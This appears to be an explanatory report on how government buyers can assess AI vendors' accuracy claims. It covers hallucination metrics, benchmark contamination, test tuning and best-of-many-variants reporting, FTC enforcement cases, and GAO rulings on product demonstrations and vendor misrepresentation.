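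Some benchmarks use the stricter kind of rule. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, Artificial Analysis (2026) credits a task only when the answer meets every criterion that experts set for it. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of its attempts, compared with 27% for its predecessor.

Accuracy has a further problem. It gives no credit for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that guesses can only gain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions and reports guessing separately. It defines the hallucination rate as:

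wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that the model got 59% of all questions wrong.

By this measure, the leading models differed widely in autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 4% and 11%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the same test.

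Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. One version of its results page listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% accuracy and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score on that page, 54. That score and its 11% hallucination rate together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. A vendor using either model could claim first place, one on accuracy and the other on net score.

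For medical summaries, the agency might well prefer the model that guesses less, since staff are less likely to notice an invented diagnosis than a gap marked "unclear". But these figures aren't enough to decide which model to choose, because AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, while a summarising system works from a file it is given.

Two tests can also share a name but measure different things. OpenAI reported a 4.2% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra. Within a week of the launch, Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model. The two organisations used different questions and may have calculated their rates from different totals. OpenAI published too little about its test for a buyer to reconcile the figures.

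An overall ranking can hide differences in models' accuracy and hallucination rates. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the firm's main index and the hallucination rate 5%.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where researchers also publish benchmarks. A contaminated model may repeat a memorized answer that it could not have worked out.

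The best-known attempt to measure the effect, now mainly of historical interest, is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied GSM8k, a popular public set of school maths problems from 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without AI help, and called the new set GSM1k. A model that had really learned arithmetic should do about equally well on both.

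That comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than chance. Other people, given 15 minutes, solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Any drop in a model's score was therefore unlikely to come from harder questions.

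The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, did consistently worse on them. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k questions word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization contributed, but the relationship was moderate. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The overfitted models could still reason to some extent. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but solved more than half of the new problems.

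The AA-Omniscience benchmark has both public and private questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the two groups and found an average difference of 0.2 points, with the public questions if anything slightly harder. Publishing some of the questions doesn't seem to have helped models in general, but one or two could have trained on them without noticeably changing the average.

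Cybersecurity tests give more cause for concern. OpenAI acknowledges on its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page that a model's exposure to past software flaws may affect its benchmark results. It therefore built an internal version of the ExploitBench test using material from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% on the public version, according to Willison, but it scored 5.5% on the internal version, or 11.5% at the reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

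Contamination may not explain the whole gap. The new items could also be much harder, and there is no sign that OpenAI matched the difficulty as Zhang and colleagues did. Still, a buyer who saw only the public score would have a very different impression of the model from one who saw both scores.

### Test tuning

A vendor that knows what kind of questions a test will include can raise its score by adjusting its product to suit them, even if it never sees the questions themselves. This is called test tuning, and it misleads a buyer when the score rises more than performance in real use.

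*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies can gain on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which AI companies advertise. Companies with models on the site can also collect many of the requests that visitors type.

Singh and colleagues trained a model several times with the same total amount of training, changing only the share of examples that came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena ranking rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. The experiment doesn't prove that any company tuned its models this way, but companies had the means. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth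 of the Arena's data.

The same thing could happen in a procurement. An agency that publishes three sample files with its solicitation gives vendors a good idea of the format, length and typical contents of the rest. Some preparation improves the product, such as training the system to read the agency's forms. Preparation becomes a problem when the system overfits to the samples.

### Reporting the best of many variants

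Developers usually have several versions of a new model and have to pick one. If they test them all and publish only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, because it was probably partly due to luck.

Singh and colleagues looked for this practice on Chatbot Arena, using records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find privately tested models, they also collected about 5,800 of the site's head-to-head comparisons from January to March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. The Arena did not require companies to publish the results for every variant. The researchers found no private models from academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew they could test this way.

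To find out what a company might gain by submitting several entries and keeping the best score, the team submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily have produced the difference. A company allowed to discard the lower score would still have ranked four places higher without improving its model. The team then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models between them, though some of that gap may have reflected a real difference in quality.

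Two pairs of models are too few to show how large the effect usually is. The researchers also ran a simulation, but the paper is inconsistent about the result. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this.

The size of the effect on an ordinary benchmark is easier to estimate. Take a test with 500 items and a model whose true accuracy is 80%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in its score, is:

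√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

Now suppose the vendor tests 27 variants, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and their chance errors are independent. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about two standard errors above the mean, so the best variant would score about 83.6%, or 3.6 points too high. A more honest rival with a true accuracy of 82% that tested its model once would probably score lower.

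In practice the errors would rarely be independent, because vendors normally run every variant on the same 500 items. An easy set of items raises all 27 scores together, so a vendor that picks the highest score gains only from chance differences between the variants. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the expected gain falls by half (√(1 − 0.75) = 0.5), to 1.8 points. Chatbot Arena is more exposed to this selection effect than a fixed benchmark, because each variant there gets different requests and voters.

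A vendor can legitimately test 27 variants and sell the best one, but it shouldn't present the score it used to choose that variant as an unbiased estimate of its performance. A new test on different items would give a fairer figure. An agency can't tell from the score alone whether the vendor used it to choose the variant, and the disclosures that OMB requires for large language models don't include how many variants the vendor tried.

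### Tasks unlike the agency's

Even an honestly reported score may mislead a buyer if the benchmark tests a different kind of work from the buyer's. When Gemini 4 Carbon topped Artificial Analysis's overall index in October 2026, it was behind at least three other models on the firm's test of long office projects. An agency that relied on the overall index to choose a model for such projects would have chosen the wrong one.

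A newer version of a model can also improve overall but get worse at the task a buyer cares about. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the overall index but fell 14 points on a test of answering questions about software, because it was more likely than the previous version to leave out key facts. For an agency worried about missing diagnoses, that would be alarming if the same problem occurred with medical files, which only a test on medical files could show.

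Benchmark designers choose tasks for their own reasons, and government work is often not a priority. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. They deliberately left out government because they wanted the fields where the most advanced models would have the greatest impact.

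Some public benchmarks are closer to what a buyer needs. MLCR-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, tests how well models reason over long, fragmented medical records of the kind that claims staff review. A public benchmark is unlikely to match the imagined purchase much more closely, and a good score would be useful evidence. But the benchmark is open, so vendors can study it and tune their products to it. Its records may also be quite different from the agency's, with fewer illegible scans or a different mix of conditions.

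### Claims that regulators have challenged

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has brought several cases over claims about AI products. Three of them show how far a seller's claims can stray from the evidence. All three ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed that the tool it sold for detecting AI-written text was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC said in its complaint that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Guessing by coin toss whether a text was written by AI would be right about 50% of the time.

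The likely explanation is a mismatch of tasks. Workado said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that its model was trained to classify only academic writing. A buyer might have found the tool useful for checking student essays but would have learned very little from using it on web pages. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence and notify eligible customers.

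IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence for either claim. A buyer could have checked the accuracy claim against public results from NIST, which tests facial recognition algorithms from many companies. According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the top 100 that NIST had tested by December 2023.

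IntelliVision also claimed it had trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The FTC also alleged that the company lacked adequate support for its claim that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video. The FTC's order, finalised in January 2025, bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent evidence.

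Evolv's case involved public buyers directly. The company sells AI-powered scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums, and claimed that they could detect all weapons. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and how well they ignored harmless personal items. BBC investigations had already found the claims false, and the BBC reported that Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The proposed order banned unsupported claims and required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts, which generally ran for several years.

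The FTC acted too late to inform some of those purchases. Government Technology reported that Baltimore's public schools had signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv earlier in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating.

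## How has GAO ruled on disputed product demonstrations?

A buyer that distrusts a vendor's published score can ask for a capability demonstration. Vendors that do badly sometimes protest to GAO, which has mostly allowed hard tests, including ones with unfamiliar data. Agencies have lost protests when they couldn't show how they reached their findings.

Most of the disputes below involved ordinary software, and one involved spoken answers about supplying intelligence analysts. None was about the accuracy of an AI model.

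### New data on the day

The most detailed example is General Dynamics' protest of the Army's 2018 purchase of battlefield intelligence software. The Army had published the 32 demonstration tasks and a sample script for them, and warned that the scenarios and data would change on the day. It left the other requirements out of the demonstration because they could involve other Army systems, and it wanted evaluators to concentrate on the vendor's product.

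Experts from the Army's training command reviewed the script, which followed an intelligence analyst's work through an entire combat mission. Each vendor brought two workstations and up to three people, only one of whom could operate the system. General Dynamics received the final script the day before its demonstration. A moderator directed each step. The vendor could ask what a step meant and explain what its system was doing, but could not ask for feedback.

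A product didn't have to complete every task to be acceptable, but the Army said it would rate a product more favourably for completing many or all of them. It said it might also consider the number of steps, speed, ease of use and any error messages. A team of seven, including four people who used the Army's existing system, judged the demonstrations, and a separate team judged the written proposals.

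The first team recorded weaknesses for General Dynamics on eight tasks, significant weaknesses on six more, and three overall deficiencies. The second team found two deficiencies in the company's written proposal. The Army rated the offer unacceptable, although its $202 million price was the lowest of the three that GAO reported. Raytheon, at $305 million, and Palantir, at $349 million, won contracts.

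General Dynamics protested that the final script differed from the sample and that the moderator's slides differed from the final script. One slide added a step, found in neither script, to unplug the system and run it on battery power. GAO compared the documents and found that the 32 tasks were identical and that the Army had mostly renumbered or reordered the steps and changed the data. GAO accepted the changes because the Army had warned in the solicitation of new scenarios and data. The official who ran the demonstrations explained that new data forced each product to do the analysis live "rather than regurgitate stale data".

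The agency buying medical summaries could use the same approach to guard against vendors tuning their products to the test. It could publish a few sample files and test the products on others, as long as it said so in the solicitation.

GAO decided the protest by interpreting one requirement. The Army wanted users to be able to change the rules "used to determine entity likeness and combine entities". For example, if a soldier and a sensor each report a tank, an analyst has to work out whether there is one tank or two. General Dynamics' software could find likely duplicates and alert the user, who then had to merge them by hand. The company argued that the rules only had to identify duplicates, and that merging them was a separate step.

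GAO held a two-day hearing on the protest, with three witnesses. The company conceded that its software could not merge duplicate reports automatically, and GAO found the company's reading of the requirement unreasonable. The Army's solicitation had defined "automated", using the example of a computer that decides two reports describe the same tank and merges them.

This flaw in the written proposal was enough to settle the case, because the Army had said that one deficiency under any technical subfactor would make a proposal unacceptable. GAO rejected the complaints about the script on their merits, but it never decided whether the evaluators were right about most of the failed tasks. The ruling therefore strongly supports changing the data after a warning, but gives less guidance on how evaluators should score a demonstration.

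Using two teams helped the Army by giving it a cross-check that a single live session would not provide. GAO noted that both teams independently concluded that the software lacked the merging feature, one after watching it and the other after reading its manual.

### A test that vendors must pass outright

The Army ran a harsher demonstration for a later purchase of intelligence software, the subject of GAO's *Integrated Modern Engineering, LLC* (2022). Each product had to complete 11 steps, and a vendor whose product missed any of them was eliminated. Vendors could request sample data in advance, but the Army withheld the real data until the day of the demonstration, when vendors had the first hour of a seven-hour session to load it.

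Integrated Modern Engineering completed two of the 11 steps. It complained that the Army supplied the data only in XML, a file format it called outdated, and said it would have completed every step with data in JSON, another common format. It also wanted more time to load the data. The Army replied that its existing systems used XML, and that the demonstration imitated a real battlefield by requiring vendors to load unfamiliar data quickly.

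GAO dismissed the protest without deciding whether the test was fair. The Army had disclosed the format and the one-hour limit in the solicitation, so the company should have objected before proposals were due on December 13, 2021. It did not protest until March 28, 2022. In April it added a point-by-point rebuttal of the evaluators' findings, and GAO rejected that as late too. The company said it believed rivals had received the data in other formats and had more time with it, but it offered no evidence.

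The company had sent the Army questions before the closing date but after the separate deadline for questions, and the Army didn't answer them. The Army was fairly accommodating in other ways. It offered an unscored session for setting up software and checking connections, and it postponed the demonstration once at the company's request. When a connection to the cloud server failed on the day, the Army paused the test, found that the company hadn't caused the problem, and resumed two days later.

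Agencies shouldn't read the dismissal as approval of all-or-nothing tests, which could give unreliable results for AI. A system that completes each step 95% of the time, with independent failures, would complete all 11 steps in only 57% of sessions (0.95¹¹), so a good product could easily lose by chance. A vendor worried about this would have to object before the closing date, when it might not yet know how reliable its product would be.

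### Coding challenges

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of Homeland Security that handles immigration applications, has repeatedly asked vendors to write working software as part of a competition. At least four losing vendors have protested, and GAO rejected all four protests.

One protest came from NCI Information Systems. REI Systems (2019), which won a contract in the same competition, described the coding challenge as a replacement for a written proposal on how the vendor would do the work. According to PubKGroup's *Protester's Failure to Provide Usable Test Application Not an Unstated Evaluation Criterion*, NCI built an application for reserving conference rooms, with three types of user account. Evaluators found that after logging in with one account, they couldn't log out and use another. This prevented them from testing other features, and they recorded several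 deficiencies.

NCI argued that the agency had used an unstated evaluation criterion, because the solicitation's list of 15 criteria didn't include separate access for each type of user. GAO agreed that the list didn't include it. But the agency had asked for a usable application that showed an understanding of security, and GAO thought this request reasonably covered logging in and out.

NCI also pointed out that some evaluators had worked around the problem. GAO replied that several others had not, even though they had used NCI's instructions. NCI explained how to log out fully during the protest, but had left this out of its proposal. Under this ruling, a vendor bears the risk that incomplete instructions will make its product hard for evaluators to use.

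In another USCIS competition, Accenture lost because of a limit on an Amazon service that Accenture said it couldn't have known about. The contract, worth about $100 million, was for data analytics and AI, which makes this the closest of the disputes to an AI purchase. Washington Technology's *Accenture loses incumbent USCIS contract* (2019) reported that each vendor had to submit a single script that would launch an interactive notebook and at least three computing environments on Amazon's cloud. Accenture, which held the existing contract, built its submission on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. The submission failed when USCIS ran it because Amazon had limited SageMaker's availability in the region Accenture had chosen, and hadn't said so publicly.

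Accenture argued that USCIS had applied an unstated requirement by penalising it for an unpublished limit. It also said that USCIS should have amended the solicitation and let vendors submit new code once it learned of the limit. GAO disagreed and, PubKGroup reports, attributed the failure to Accenture's own coding choices. USCIS hadn't told anyone to use SageMaker, and the agency said Accenture had also been too specific about where Amazon should host it.

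The ruling matters to AI vendors because many of them build on another company's model and rent computing from a third company. If the model's developer restricts access on the morning of the demonstration, the vendor may have no remedy. An agency can choose to be more lenient, as the Army was when the server connection failed.

The test also shows that a demonstration may reveal little about the AI itself. Accenture's submission wouldn't launch, and USCIS couldn't judge from that failure whether the company's analytics were any good.

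USCIS used a more elaborate test in a $305.6 million competition that Slalom lost to IBM. According to Washington Technology's *GAO decision shows how subjective 'best practices' are* (2024), vendors received a problem statement and demonstrated a solution in person 12 days later, with 40 minutes to present and 20 to answer questions. The agency then gave them instructions for improving their software on the spot, with five hours to do the work and an hour to demonstrate the result.

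Slalom didn't put the database holding the test data in a private section of the network. It also didn't use an image scanning tool, so it missed vulnerabilities in its system. Evaluators lowered its confidence rating as a result. Slalom protested that the solicitation didn't require vendors to secure the database, and that it had protected the data more simply. But the agency had told vendors it would judge whether their process followed "best practices", and GAO noted that the stated criteria specifically covered security practices. GAO found that the evaluators reasonably concluded that Slalom's omissions compromised the system's security.

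The Slalom ruling shows that GAO will tolerate a fairly vague standard when the agency's reading of it is sensible. It doesn't settle how far an agency can go in giving vendors new instructions during a test, because Slalom's complaint was about the security criteria. Lucas Hanback, a procurement lawyer quoted by Washington Technology, advised vendors faced with an undefined "best practice" to ask the agency what it means, or to protest before the award. A clearer standard would also help the agency, because a test that leaves "best practices" undefined partly measures how well vendors guess what the term covers.

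GAO ruled for USCIS again in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Steampunk Holds on to $259 Million Immigration Agency Order* (2026) reported in February that Highlight Technologies had lost a protest over a live coding challenge. USCIS had concluded that the company didn't meet the solicitation's requirements, and Highlight failed to show that this was wrong. Steampunk kept its $259 million order, and IntelliBridge kept one worth $257 million.

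### A capability the vendor didn't show

A vendor can do well on everything it demonstrates and still lose credit for something it left out. This happened to IDEMIA in the 2023 dispute over Homeland Security's identity-card system. The company had mentioned unstaffed remote enrolment but hadn't demonstrated it.

The evaluators had found 27 strengths and no weaknesses in IDEMIA's technical approach. Two of those strengths came from the scenario in which the company could have shown the feature. But the source selection authority called the omission "a significant unknown" and counted it as a risk.

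Homeland Security acknowledged that it had never expressly told vendors to demonstrate unstaffed enrolment. GAO still upheld the finding, because a careful vendor could have seen that the feature mattered. Unstaffed enrolment was a major element of the planned system, and the department had asked vendors for "evidence or proof" that their products could do the work.

IDEMIA won its protest, but because of errors in how the department evaluated its past performance. Its complaint about the demonstration failed.

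The ruling gives an agency a way to treat gaps in a demonstration. In the medical-records purchase, suppose the solicitation described handwritten notes as a major part of the files, and a vendor demonstrated its system only on typed pages. The agency could reasonably count the handwriting as a risk. A finding that the system couldn't read handwriting would be harder to defend, because nobody had tested it.

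### Scores without working

The test at issue in GAO's *Swets Information Services* decision (2014) looked very objective. The Department of Veterans Affairs was buying access to an online database of drug information. Each vendor's representative shared a screen with three evaluators and looked up 15 specific items. For each item, the evaluators recorded whether the product provided accurate and complete information and how many screen selections it took to get there. They rated one or two selections exceptional, three to five satisfactory, and six or more unsatisfactory.

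Swets offered two databases. VA rejected one and compared the other with a product from Cox that cost $139,555 (42%) more. VA chose Cox's product because the contracting officer reasoned that fewer clicks could mean quicker care for veterans.

Swets then repeated the searches and saved an image of every screen. It counted 52 selections for the rejected product and 51 for the other, whereas VA had counted 74 and 61. To compare two blood thinners, for example, Swets needed four selections with either product, but VA had recorded seven. On VA's scale, four selections was satisfactory and seven was unsatisfactory.

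VA could not explain its numbers. The evaluators' worksheets gave only the total for each item. VA said that the evaluators had agreed on a method beforehand and had counted menus and sub-menus. Later in the protest, it said they had also counted pressing Enter to accept a drug's name as a selection. Swets showed that all three products handled drug names the same way but had received different counts.

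GAO sustained this part of the protest because it couldn't tell how the evaluators had reached their totals. It recommended that VA reevaluate the Cox product and the cheaper Swets product and make a new decision.

GAO upheld VA's rejection of the other Swets product. One item required the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with poor kidney function, with supporting references. The product displayed the dose under the heading "Manufacturer's recommendations" but didn't cite a source. The Swets representative said that the dose came from the drug's package insert. VA concluded that the references were incomplete. GAO described this as "a close call" but found it reasonable, since VA had asked for complete references and the representative had needed to supply the missing source.

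The same evaluators made both findings in the same set of demonstrations. They had written down what was wrong in the case of the missing reference, so GAO could check their explanation against the page on the screen, but it had only a total to check for the clicks.

Swets also argued that clicks were a poor measure of how well a database serves patients. GAO refused to consider this argument because VA had announced the measure in advance and Swets hadn't objected in time. An agency can therefore defend a badly chosen measure more easily than a badly recorded result. If the agency buying medical summaries announced that it would score them mainly on length, and no vendor objected before the deadline, a protest probably wouldn't fix the measure.

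Buyers of AI have an extra reason to record details. Swets could rebuild VA's test because a database normally takes the same path to the same page each time. A generative model may produce a different summary of the same file on each run, so rerunning it could not settle a dispute about a missing diagnosis. Evaluators would need to save each summary, its source file, their notes on every error, and the model's version and settings.

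### Findings that the recordings didn't support

In *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency lost before GAO even though it had recordings. The agency was hiring a contractor to provide intelligence analysis for US Central Command, so there was no product to test, and it judged quality entirely on oral presentations. Vendors received three multi-part questions 72 hours ahead and a scenario on the day. The vendor with the highest technical evaluation would win if its price was fair and reasonable.

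General Dynamics Information Technology won with an offer of $815 million, higher than SOS International's $807 million and Amentum's $790 million. SOS International and the winner both received a "high confidence" rating. SOS International had four findings in its favour and one against, compared with three in favour and none against for the winner.

The one finding against SOS International appeared to GAO to be a mistake. The evaluators believed that the company had answered a question about video systems by citing experience with a military network that had been out of use for more than eight years. GAO listened to the answer and heard no reference to the network. The company had mentioned a network of that name once, in reply to another question, but the evaluators hadn't based their finding on that reply.

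The source selection authority had used the finding to explain why the winner was better. Without it, the two companies would have had the same rating and no negative findings. GAO couldn't say who would then have come first, and it sustained the protest.

Amentum, which held the existing contract, had a different complaint. The evaluators marked it down for not mentioning any plan to "upskill" the current workforce and gave the winner credit for its plan. But Amentum used the word "upskill" on the recording when it described its training. Both companies had proposed comprehensive programs, and the agency couldn't explain why the winner's raised its confidence and Amentum's lowered it. GAO concluded that the agency had held Amentum to a stricter standard.

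GAO rejected Amentum's other arguments about upskilling. The buying agency hadn't listed upskilling as a criterion, but it had asked vendors about training, hiring and the handover from the existing contractor, and GAO considered upskilling a natural part of those subjects. GAO also ruled that the agency could mention upskilling in several findings, because each concerned a different part of the evaluation.

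A recording gives GAO better evidence than the evaluators' memories, so it protects an agency only if the agency's findings are right. The Defense Intelligence Agency could have avoided much of this by playing back the relevant few minutes before it finished its report. For a software test, evaluators could note the time in the recording or the line in the system's log that supports each finding. That would take some staff time, but far less than the re-evaluation of every vendor that GAO recommended.

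### What agencies may and may not do

Under these rulings, an agency can publish the tasks and keep the exact data secret, if the solicitation says so. It can penalise a flaw that its criteria don't name but reasonably cover, such as a broken log-out function in an application that is supposed to be usable. It can treat a vendor's failure to demonstrate an important capability as a risk, and it can hold vendors responsible for their own instructions and choice of tools.

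If a vendor produces good evidence against a score, the agency cannot rely on that score unless it can explain it. It also cannot mark a vendor down for something the vendor didn't say, or credit one vendor and penalise another for much the same thing. Changing the tasks or data without warning would also be a serious risk, because the Army's warning was central to GAO's ruling on the changed script.

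These conclusions come from a small and uneven set of disputes. All four coding cases involved USCIS, and both Army cases came from the same contracting office. GAO does not rule on the merits of protests that end in corrective action, so some of the worst-run tests may never appear in its decisions.

An older ruling seems at first to contradict the idea that an agency can hold vendors to its announced test. In GAO's *Carahsoft Technology Corporation; Allied Technology Group* (2008), GSA was adding human resources services, including payroll, to its catalogue of pre-approved vendors. GSA required vendors to run set test cases on data it supplied, and warned that it would consider anything they described but didn't demonstrate riskier.

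In a joint demonstration lasting two to three hours, Carahsoft and Allied showed the payroll software with sample data that a subcontractor had created for commercial customers, instead of running payroll on GSA's data. GSA gave both companies contracts for other services but left out payroll. GAO sustained the protests, even though GSA had a strong position by the reasoning in the later cases.

GSA lost because its records didn't support excluding the companies. Its evaluators' final report gave them a middling rating and "moderate risk" for the part of the evaluation that included payroll, and offered no reason for excluding them. During the protest, GSA first said the evaluators had found a high risk, then that the contracting officer had independently judged the companies unacceptable, and finally that the evaluators had implicitly done so. GSA had made no audio or video recording of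 the demonstration and hadn't kept all the evaluation documents.

GSA also argued that it had nothing to evaluate without a demonstration on its own data. GAO called this "both inaccurate and unfair" because the companies had described their payroll approach in writing and shown the software working on other data.

The companies claimed that a GSA official knew they planned to substitute their own data and hadn't objected, but they couldn't name the official, and GAO didn't accept the claim. GAO told GSA to judge the demonstration against the solicitation's instructions and criteria, without deciding that vendors may substitute their own data. GSA might then have been able to exclude payroll properly by explaining why a demonstration on commercial data left too much risk for a federal payroll.

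Under the ruling, an agency can count a departure from the announced test against a vendor, but it must still consider what the vendor did show and record why that wasn't enough. GAO said that if GSA had lost too much of the evidence to do this, it should promptly arrange another partial demonstration.

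## What happens when a vendor's claim is disputed without a demonstration?

Agencies often judge products from written proposals alone. A vendor may claim that its system finds 98% of diagnoses, and the evaluators may never see it summarise a file.

GAO generally lets evaluators accept a vendor's statement that its product meets a requirement without testing the claim, unless they know of significant evidence that it's wrong. But evaluators can't ignore plain errors. GAO (2023) sustained a protest against the Army partly because the evaluation of a company's past performance relied on factual inaccuracies.

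Evaluators may also decline to believe a claim. A vendor must submit an adequately written proposal or risk a poor evaluation, according to a GAO decision quoted by Wifcon, a website on federal contracting. If a vendor gave the 98% figure without saying which files it had used or who had checked the summaries, the agency could reasonably give the figure little credit. An evaluator who knew that another agency had measured 80% for the same version would find it hard to defend accepting the 98% without comment.

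### Savings without data

The clearest example is a 2020 competition to support the Army's computer networks. One bidder was NCI Information Systems, the company that lost the USCIS coding challenge over a log-out problem. According to GAO's *NCI Information Systems, Inc* (2020), it proposed using EMPOWER, its own AI platform, to automate some of the work and lower staffing costs.

The Army rated NCI's proposal "marginal", mainly because of two significant weaknesses, both concerning EMPOWER. The solicitation required a rating of at least "acceptable", so NCI could not win, although its $48.5 million price was about $4.8 million below the winner's.

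One was about permission to use the tool. EMPOWER was not on the list of products approved for the Army's network, and NCI's proposal didn't show that the tool had an authority to operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system. NCI argued that the Army had applied an unstated evaluation criterion. GAO disagreed because the solicitation made the Army's cybersecurity regulation mandatory. NCI also argued that the Army would only be acquiring restricted rights in EMPOWER, not purchasing it, but GAO found that reading unreasonable.

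The other weakness was about staffing. The Army compared NCI's plan with the number of people the work had needed in the past, and concluded that the proposal lacked "sufficient technical details on the tool" to show that fewer people could do it. NCI objected that the Army was penalising it twice for the same problem. It also said it would cut staff only in later years, and would keep its first-year staffing if the savings didn't appear.

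GAO accepted that the two concerns overlapped, since a tool has to run before it can save labour, but it considered them distinct. The staffing concern was about "the lack of data to support the staffing efficiencies" and the risk of having too few people if the savings didn't happen. NCI's promise to keep its first-year staffing didn't resolve this concern, because the evaluators thought those numbers were also too low.

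An agency can therefore refuse to credit an AI tool with savings that the vendor hasn't supported. GAO did not need to decide how much support would be enough. Its decision describes no test of EMPOWER, so the tool may have worked as well as NCI said. The decision is also a weaker precedent because the network problem made the Army doubt that it could use EMPOWER at all. A vendor with an approved tool and one small trial to support its figures would have a better argument than NCI did.

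In the medical-records purchase, a vendor might promise that its summaries will halve the time staff spend on each file. The agency would be in a stronger position if its solicitation asked for evidence, such as the number of files in a trial and the hours staff spent with and without the system.

### When a rival says the claim is false

If an agency believes the winning vendor's claim, a losing vendor can allege that the claim was a material misrepresentation. Such a misrepresentation can invalidate the evaluation and lead the winner to lose the contract. As GAO explains in *McLane Advanced Technologies, LLC* (2022), the loser must show that the statement was false, that the agency relied on it, and that it was likely to have a significant impact on the evaluation.

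The reliance requirement decided that case. The Army wanted support for software that keeps track of its property. McLane lost to a cheaper competitor and alleged that the winner had falsely claimed to have current experience with the software and a development centre in Temple, Texas. McLane said it was leasing the Texas facility itself. It argued that three strengths in the winner's evaluation depended on these claims.

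The evaluators answered that they had credited the winner's method. For example, they assigned one strength for a seven-step process for installing software updates. The winner had described the steps as things its team already did, but the Army said it would have valued them anyway. The solicitation hadn't asked about experience or facilities. GAO denied the protest without deciding whether the statements were false.

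GAO took a similar view of a vendor that said it had "managed" and "led" a joint venture's contract, although the protester was the managing member. According to PubKGroup's *When a Misrepresentation Doesn't Matter*, GAO found the evaluation would have come out the same way regardless.

GAO has sustained protests when the agency's own records tied the false statement to the result, as it did in the following two cases. In *Integration Technologies Group, Inc* (2003), the winner of a contract to maintain computers and printers had named IBM as a team member, but IBM had only sent it a proposal to do nearly all of the work, which the winner knew would break the solicitation's limit on subcontracting. In a later case, the winner listed a specialist who had already told it that she was committed to a competitor, ASRC Federal. PubKGroup notes that the Department of Health and Human Services had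 credited the winner with a strength for including her, and had found that this strength made its offer superior to ASRC's.

An agency can also act before GAO rules. Judge Kaplan's opinion in *NetCentrics Corporation v. USA* describes how a Defense Department office investigated a competitor's protest and concluded that NetCentrics had misrepresented a proposed manager's employment status and availability. The office took back the contract it had awarded to NetCentrics, which then sued, arguing that any inaccuracy was immaterial.

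These disputes were about people, partners and experience, and a letter or an email can disprove a claim about those. An accuracy score is harder to challenge. A vendor that tested 27 variants and reported the best result may have told the literal truth. A protester's lawyers can often see the winner's proposal under a protective order, but the agency can't hand over test logs it never collected. The protester might need an independent test of the same version, the kind of evidence the FTC cited against Workado.

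The outcome would also depend on what the evaluators wrote. If they recorded "98% accuracy" as a strength and used it to justify a higher price, a false figure would very likely be material, but if they credited only the vendor's procedure for checking summaries, the award could stand even if the vendor had invented the figure. This is a reasonable way to decide who should win, but it means a protest won't necessarily penalize a vendor for a false score.

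### How few rulings concern AI accuracy

Rulings about an AI system's measured accuracy are hard to find. Most of the closest cases were decided on other grounds, and none depended on an AI benchmark score.

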